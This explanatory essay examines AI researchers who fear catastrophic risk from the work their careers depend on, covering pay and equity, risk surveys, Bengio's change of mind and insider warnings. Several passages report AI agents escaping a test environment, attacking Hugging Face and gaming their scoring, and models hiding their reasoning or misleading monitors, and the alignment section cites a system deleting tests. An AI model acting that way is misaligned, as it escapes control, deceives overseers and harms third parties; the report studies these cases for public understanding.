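# AI researchers who come to fear the work their careers are built on

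## Why advancing AI and fearing it conflict in a researcher's career

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that further progress in their field could end in disaster, yet their salaries, promotions and reputations depend on that progress. A researcher may be promoted and admired by colleagues for making a model reason better, and still think that models which reason better could one day kill a great many people. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio described this as hard to bear for insiders, especially those who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing good through science.

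People with such fears also work inside AI companies. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Two months later, Anthropic went public at a price that made the average employee's holdings worth about $44 million, according to an estimate in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

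Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by developing a training method that lets a model write longer computer programs without mistakes. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, for example by testing whether a chatbot will help a stranger make a nerve agent. Alignment, a part of safety research, means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. If a user asks a coding system to make a program pass its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one may delete the tests.

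A frontier company trains the most capable AI models of its time, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in 2026. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help. Companies use "catastrophic" more loosely. Anthropic warned investors of a "catastrophic AI-related incident" whose damages might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An accident could cause damages that large without killing anyone.

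Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, as when a model designs and runs the experiments for training its successor. It is a business goal as well as a fear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) read the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, together with a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants at frontier companies said that their colleagues regularly discuss recursive self-improvement and that these conversations are encouraged.

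### What an AI career rewards

An AI career usually starts with papers, and in computer science the most prestigious ones often appear at conferences rather than in journals. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimated how much such a paper helps on the job market. They studied a leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, because it publishes rejected submissions and referees' scores as well as accepted papers. Among some 18,000 first-time submitters, they compared people whose papers were accepted with people who had similar scores and job histories but whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. Students and postdoctoral researchers gained the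 most.

The estimate holds only if the matched authors would otherwise have had similar careers, and the paper is a discussion draft that hasn't been peer reviewed. Its "top firms" are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so a move to OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't count. Still, a student deciding whether to submit a worrying result has a good deal to lose by withholding it.

A method that thousands of teams adopt brings its inventor thousands of citations, whatever those teams build with it. Most of the credit for a finding goes to whoever reports it first, so a researcher who spends six months thinking about its dangers may lose that credit to someone who publishes sooner.

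Access to computing power may decide where an ambitious researcher works, because few universities can afford the machines needed to train a large model. Industry accounted for 90% of notable AI models by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who leaves a frontier company over its risks also loses the computing power needed for frontier research.

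Money is another source of conflict. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and earnings. Their figures and those of Miserocchi and colleagues show researchers moving to companies and pay gaps widening at the top.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
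| Share of US AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Top 1% yearly earnings in industry, 2015 dollars | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Top 1% yearly earnings in academia, 2015 dollars | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) | Akcigit and colleagues |
| Computer science PhDs in academia three years after graduating | 61% (2005) | 47% (2020) | Miserocchi and colleagues |
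| Computer science PhDs joining one of six big technology companies | 5% (2005) | 11% (2020) | Miserocchi and colleagues |

The earnings series ends in 2021 and excludes unexercised stock options, so it is a poor guide to pay in the boom that followed. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cited. Fortune (2025) put the average professor's salary at $155,000 and said that corporate research jobs could pay people with doctorates up to five times as much.

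Anthropic's listing in November 2026 produced even larger sums. Fore reported that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, with early hires holding far more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower value for the company. Both firms relied on models because the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

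Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results, so much of their wealth still depended on the share price. At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Under ordinary terms, an employee who resigns forfeits the unvested options. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive said that very few staff had left and that they understood what they would give up. That is a plausible reason for the low turnover, but people may also stay because they like the work or believe in the company's purpose.

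Company stock also gives safety researchers and capabilities researchers a shared financial interest. Both gain when the company's models sell and stand to lose if it slows down while its rivals carry on.

Admiration is harder to measure than pay, citations or computing power, none of which falls when a researcher comes to think disaster is more likely. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 podcast that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. She thinks the label affects how many young people choose safety over capabilities work, although technical safety research seems better protected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Her evidence comes from conversation and observation, and doesn't show how many people changed course.

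### What a worried researcher can stop

An academic may watch other people scale up an idea that came from decades of open research. Bengio is an unusually clear example. He worked on attention, a technique that lets a neural network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. He says that work led to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A professor in his position can drop the next project, leave the next result unpublished or steer students towards other questions, but cannot take back published ideas or bring back former students who have gone into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI doctoral graduates go straight into industry.

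The company researcher who trains models is much closer to the technology. She can refuse a task, point out a danger before a training run begins, or keep quiet about a half-formed idea. If colleagues depend on her skill, her refusal may delay the company by weeks. But she cannot cancel a run that the company's leaders want, and owning shares hardly changes this. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' joint company holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a trust generally elects the majority of directors. A special class of employee stock votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would give employees some influence as a group when they vote with the founders.

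Academic and company researchers also differ in who receives their results. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with others who moved between academic posts. Three years later, those who had gone to industry published about 64% fewer papers relative to the comparison group, and their patenting had risen more than sixfold. An academic who publishes a dangerous method makes it available to everyone at once, while a company researcher gives it first to an employer, which may keep it secret, use it, or do both.

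A safety researcher at a frontier company can find a fault before release, build a test for it and argue for delay. Executives decide whether to delay the release, unless they have given the safety team power to block it. But good test results also help to clear a model for sale. If the researcher quits, training continues with one fewer person looking for faults. Anthropic's alignment-science lead was still working there when he gave his odds in reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the danger.

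Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics increasingly hold second jobs, so a professor who worries about what companies do with her ideas may also work for one.

### How it differs from conflict of interest, whistleblowing and regret

A hypothetical case helps separate this conflict from similar ones. Ines, a researcher at a frontier AI company, has found a training method that matches the usual quality in small trials with a third of the usual computing power. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI development ends in human extinction, and she has not yet shown the method to anyone.

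Her 10% estimate describes the whole field's course, and her own choice can change it only by a smaller amount. Suppose handing over the method would raise the figure to 10.1%. With about eight billion people alive, that extra tenth of a percentage point comes to eight million expected deaths. She can't measure a change that small, and a colleague might argue that it is zero. Whatever the exact number, she faces a conflict because she thinks her contribution may add to the danger, yet she earns pay and standing by making it.

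Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to respond to a possible nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi thought was about 10% likely. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ines could not honestly write in a paper that an AI disaster is coming, but she can still decide that a 10% chance of one is far too high to carry on as usual.

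An ordinary conflict of interest exists when someone has a duty to judge fairly and a private stake in the verdict, as when a referee owns shares in the company whose paper she is reviewing. It can exist even if she sees no danger in the work. The usual remedies are to disclose the stake, sell it or let someone else judge. Selling all her shares would still leave Ines building something she fears and winning promotion for it. She would lose that fear if she came to think there was no risk, but if she still owned the shares, she would be a poor choice to review her own method's safety.

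A researcher's stake in AI may bias their estimate of what it can do. Sceptics in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that frontier companies have reason to exaggerate their systems' abilities because they answer to investors. Another participant called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". On these accounts, where researchers work influences the estimates on both sides.

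A whistleblower is an insider who reveals wrongdoing or concealment to somebody who can act on it. Ines may have nothing to reveal, because her employer can obey every law and state the danger openly, as Anthropic did when it told investors in its prospectus that its models might act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The line between openness and concealment can blur. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, and a large enough gap between what managers believe and what they tell the public would amount to concealment. If Ines learned that her managers had hidden a failed safety test from a regulator, she would have something to report, but her dilemma about the method would remain.

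People feel regret about choices they have already made. Bengio expressed it when he called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for having ignored the harmful uses of science, though he also had to decide what to work on next. Ines still has a choice while her method is only on her own computer. Once her company has trained a model with it and two rivals have copied it, she can only regret her choice or be glad of it, but by then she will probably have another idea that nobody else has seen.

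## How many AI researchers fear their own work

The share of AI researchers who fear a catastrophe is about 3% or about half, depending on the question. In mid-2024, 3.4% of the researchers who described their biggest worry about AI named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. That December, 51% of another sample gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something about as bad. Both questions were about AI as a whole, not whether the researchers' own papers or products added to the danger, so a researcher could fear a catastrophe and still think her own work harmless.

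### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there have been four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, recalled the 2022 results. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10% when the question specified that humans lost control of advanced systems. These figures are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all of them combined. If different people answered the two versions, that may explain some of the gap, but the added wording seems to have doubled the estimate.

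In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes it as the largest survey of its kind at the time. One question asked how likely future AI progress was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this question. A minority gave very large figures, which raised the mean. The question had no deadline, although AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also included a version limited to the next 100 years.

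About 68% of respondents in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines came to outperform people at every task. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five major conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 1,489 people answered, of whom 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

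Worry seems to have increased only slightly between 2023 and 2024, even though the median doubled. The mean rose by just two percentage points. People asked for a probability tend to pick round figures, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest number of respondents move from one to the other. AI Impacts may also have reached a somewhat different mix of people.

Respondents' views on timing changed more clearly. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*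 (2026) notes in a discussion of framing effects that the gap was about 69 years in 2023.

If the wording of a question can shift a forecast date by half a century, it can presumably shift an estimate of extinction risk too. AI Impacts warns that experts may be poor judges of an unprecedented risk. Its surveys are good evidence that many researchers think the danger is far from negligible, but only weak evidence that it is 10% rather than 3% or 25%.

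### Asking for the biggest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers about their worries and left them to raise extinction themselves. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 authors of AI papers from an online preprint archive, then emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, in which 3,718 respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

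The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk, fewer than complained of hype.

That 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They read each answer by hand and assigned it up to three of 51 categories. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk. "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went into a separate safety category, although the respondent may well have had a catastrophe in mind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) Alignment and control made up another 4.0%, safety 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Together, the four categories account for at most 10%, and less if some answers fell into more than one.

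Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she says the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Even on the broadest count, about nine in ten gave a different answer.

Their answers to other questions were mostly optimistic. About 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

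In the UCL survey, the questions on responsibility come closest to measuring how people feel about their own work. Two-thirds agreed that those who create AI systems should be held responsible for the real-world effects. But nearly a quarter of the open answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all dangers that come from how other people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for what it does with the results. A researcher who thinks this way can worry a great deal about AI without fearing her own work.

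### Why the answers differ

| Survey | Date | Response rate | What the researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 10% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 7.6% | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |

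The hypothetical researcher Ines, with her 10% estimate, would be among AI Impacts' 51%. If the UCL team had asked for her biggest worry, she might have written that governments will use AI to spy on their citizens, because she considers that almost certain. Her two answers are consistent. Someone who gave extinction 5% could also name misuse first for the same reason.

If a survey lets people name only one worry, they may well choose a harm that is likely or that they can already see. If it asks for the probability of extinction, they have to give a number for an outcome they may not have thought about for months. They can answer zero, but few scientists would want to defend that much certainty.

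O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that a single probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the wording for promoting the idea of an existential threat. In her *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings of the survey's methods have led people to underrate it. The open question has its own bias, because it counts only what comes first to mind and misses a respondent's second-greatest fear.

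Researchers' worries also vary with whether they think AGI is inevitable. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that it was and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group were much more likely to worry about hype.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why they disagree about AI risk. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may fail to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning about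 these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. One survey can't settle which, and career pressures may shape both what researchers read and what they conclude.

### Who answers, and who counts as an AI researcher

About nine in ten people invited to the 2024 surveys did not reply. The previous year's response rate was 15%, and a reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't care about AI risk may never have opened that survey and would probably have given lower estimates. The reader also credited Grace's team with taking steps against this bias.

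The possible error is large. In December 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 people, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That is just under 4% of the number of addresses AI Impacts had emailed. The people who didn't reply would presumably not all have answered zero, but the result applies to half the field only if they resemble those who did reply.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These respondents might expect powerful systems soon and therefore fear them more, or they might expect the systems to turn out well.

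A self-selected group can answer very differently. Before a public discussion of existential risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. The audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers and was asked more than two years later, but people who attend a discussion of existential risk are likely to take it seriously already.

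Survey results also depend on who counts as an AI researcher. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at a few elite venues. The UCL team accepted anyone who had put a paper in one of four AI-related sections of the archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, whereas Akcigit and colleagues found that most AI researchers in the United States already worked in industry. The two groups differ in country and definition, but the UCL sample clearly has a large share of academics.

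Neither survey is a good basis for estimating how many of the people who train the most capable models fear their work. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few of them, because frontier companies now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, who disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement was possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be.

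Both large surveys are also old for this field. Cybernews ran a newer poll in October 2026, but it had only 103 respondents. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use it. The sample is too small to show a trend, but its mix of hope, fear and concern about misuse resembles that of 2024.

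### Warnings from inside the frontier companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it. Nobody had told them to do this. Nolan reported that the attack and other unauthorised actions by models at OpenAI and Anthropic had spooked many researchers inside the companies. That month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development.

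When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two colleagues who were staying publicly backed him. One was Evan Hubinger, the alignment-science lead, who put the risk at more than 10% and said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and was not clearly on track to get one. He also called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, so his estimate depends on what companies build next.

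Hubinger's estimate is a good deal more alarming than the typical answer in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, although Nolan noted that the figure was close to the survey's 10%. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline. Someone could put the survey's outcome at 10% and extinction within ten years at 1%.

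The other colleague, Samuel Marks, leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing what models are thinking. Stressing that he was speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his view, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

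Marks is well placed to hear what senior colleagues think, but he gave no count. If he is right, one reason may be that senior staff have seen more worrying results. Another may be that they joined earlier, when a larger share of recruits came because of the danger. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the aim of avoiding catastrophe and attracted people who shared that aim. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover outcomes well short of extinction.

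The UCL survey offers little support for the idea that people in industry are generally more afraid. Karanam found that industry and academic researchers named existential risk about equally often, and that industry researchers were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. But the survey counts any company that employs AI researchers as industry, and it is two years older than Marks's remark. Anthropic's senior staff could be very frightened without changing those averages.

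Other researchers have given figures so different that averaging them would make little sense:

- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and called that an absurdly high number, according to SMARTmania.
- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without saying by when, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
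- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to the same work.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but did not put a number on the risk (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

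Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published the statements by Nanda and Irving in a set of filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade acknowledges that the twelve aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

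On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about the internal debates. They said the models were becoming difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some had learned to hide their reasoning or give human monitors a false account of it. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

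Some of her sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew about the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. The spokesperson added that delays in the early training of a recent model had given the company time to improve security. As Mills reported their replies, neither company disputed that many employees were worried.

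Two dozen consistent accounts are good evidence of an argument inside the companies, but much weaker evidence of how many employees are on each side. Even if every source had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about half a percent of its 5,300 staff, and some worked at neither company. Colleagues who think the models are fine have little reason to contact a reporter. A person can also oppose releasing a model because it could help criminals break into banks, without expecting it to kill everyone.

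Public statements also don't show how common these fears are. Hubinger and Marks put their names to views that could embarrass their employer, so their statements are hard to dismiss as idle talk. But nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the posts and silently agreed or disagreed. We would learn more from a confidential survey of everyone at a frontier company, with one question about extinction and another about the employee's own work, than from another dozen interviews.

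### Researchers who think the fear is misplaced

Some researchers reject the extinction estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks they are unscientific because they can't be falsified. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

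Geoffrey Hinton, who shares the fear, concedes part of this. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Khlaaf is right that no experiment can check the 10%. But researchers can test some of the steps toward disaster, such as whether models break out of closed environments or deceive the people who monitor them. The events of July bear on the first of these, but they don't show how a model would get from breaking into a company to killing everyone on Earth.

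Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of those remaining steps. In a common scenario, an AI system designs a virus that wipes people out. Xing compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions. He said the temperature, the order and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He argued that if making one were easy, drug design would be easy too.

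Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, suggested in the same article that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing the virus. The system would then have someone to do the physical work, but that person would still face every difficulty on Xing's list. Xing's argument is a good reason to consider an engineered plague less likely. It has less force against Hinton's other examples, which include devastating cyberattacks and causing chaos just by talking to people.

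Others accept that AI is dangerous but think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this case to AI researchers in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that a listener told Tufekci that researchers already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction. "I don’t really see these discussions," she answered. "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

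Landymore also relays a complaint by the journalist Alex Reisner, who attended the conference for The Atlantic. Reisner noticed that Bengio warned of future AI systems influencing public opinion but did not mention the fake videos that already do so. Scientific American's list of neglected harms includes discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

The UCL answers make the charge of distraction hard to sustain against researchers as a whole, though it fits conference talks and newspaper coverage better. Most respondents named harms that are already here or close at hand, and Reisner himself thought many developers were working on tangible problems while the famous ones talked about imagined ones.

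A person can also fear extinction because of what is happening now. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. He sees the loss of human control as the result of many such handovers. For someone who shares his view, a campaign against autonomous weapons addresses a present harm and reduces the risk of a later catastrophe.

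Many of the researchers who answered the UCL survey dismissed fears of rogue AI. One wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but feared what criminals, armies and greedy companies would do with much less intelligent systems. Another was tired of people who talked about AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie" and thought they should understand it about as well as they understand a washing machine. Only 1.4% of respondents said that nothing about AI worried them, including one who reasoned that "it's just a software."

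## How a career shapes what a researcher believes about danger

Until the end of 2022, Yoshua Bengio was largely unworried about AI. He expected that machines able to match people were decades or centuries away, and he felt good about helping to build them. By the summer of 2023, he was warning the US Senate about the dangers.

Bengio wrote his 2023 essay about how his views had changed partly to correct a headline. On 31 May the BBC's website had reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else, but *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in a newsletter for AI developers, repeated the word. He says he was changing his mind about whether his work still matched his values.

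### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* before the book came out in 2019. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people could lose control of machines that are more capable than humans and have different goals. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He later described himself as "somehow looking the other way".

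Several beliefs made this easy. Human-level AI seemed very far off, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected large benefits to society long before any danger. He also assumed that dangerous systems would work quite differently from existing ones, which made it hard to design safeguards for them. A reasonable person could have believed all of this in 2019, and many did. But researchers who wait to see a dangerous design before working on safeguards may not start until someone is already building it.

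Bengio was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks what he calls "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested to him that it was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned visibly better, yet he thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental and had just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked some ingredients for reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them.

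He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years (roughly 2028 to 2043), with 90% confidence. He also took up Geoffrey Hinton's argument that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it, because computers can copy what they learn to one another. They can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking, which is about 39 bits a second.

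Bengio then signed a public letter asking for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4 and read further about AI safety. He concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which made him question what he had been doing with his career. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like learning "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

Bengio had known Russell's argument about control for some four years, and what changed in 2023 was mainly how soon he expected the danger. One explanation is that he responded sensibly to evidence. A person with no stake in AI might also have thought the danger was remote in 2019 and changed her mind on seeing GPT-4. Another is that he had been using his belief that the danger was remote to avoid an argument he didn't want to face. His search for ChatGPT's failures fits the second explanation a little better, although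 a good scientist would also test a new system for weaknesses.

Bengio now favors bias as the explanation for his earlier calm. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, he wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. In 2023 he had said only that cognitive biases were probably still affecting his thinking. He wrote the later account to persuade others to change course, and people who have changed sides often judge their former selves by what they believe now. His letter is useful testimony about how the avoidance felt, but it can't establish how much of his earlier calm came from bias and how much from the evidence he had.

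In the spring of 2024, Yoshua Bengio began the project that became LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in 2025. It had about 40 staff by July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its researchers want to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates which statements are true but has no goals of its own, and use it as a guardrail on companies' models. After the attack on Hugging Face that summer, Bengio came to expect trouble sooner. He said LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals as a result (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He also said he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and that, "like most humans", he had concentrated on the good side of his work.

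### Two colleagues with similar careers

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. All three had worked on neural networks when few others believed in them. They disagree about the dangers of deep learning, so a career in the field does not by itself determine what a researcher believes about those dangers.

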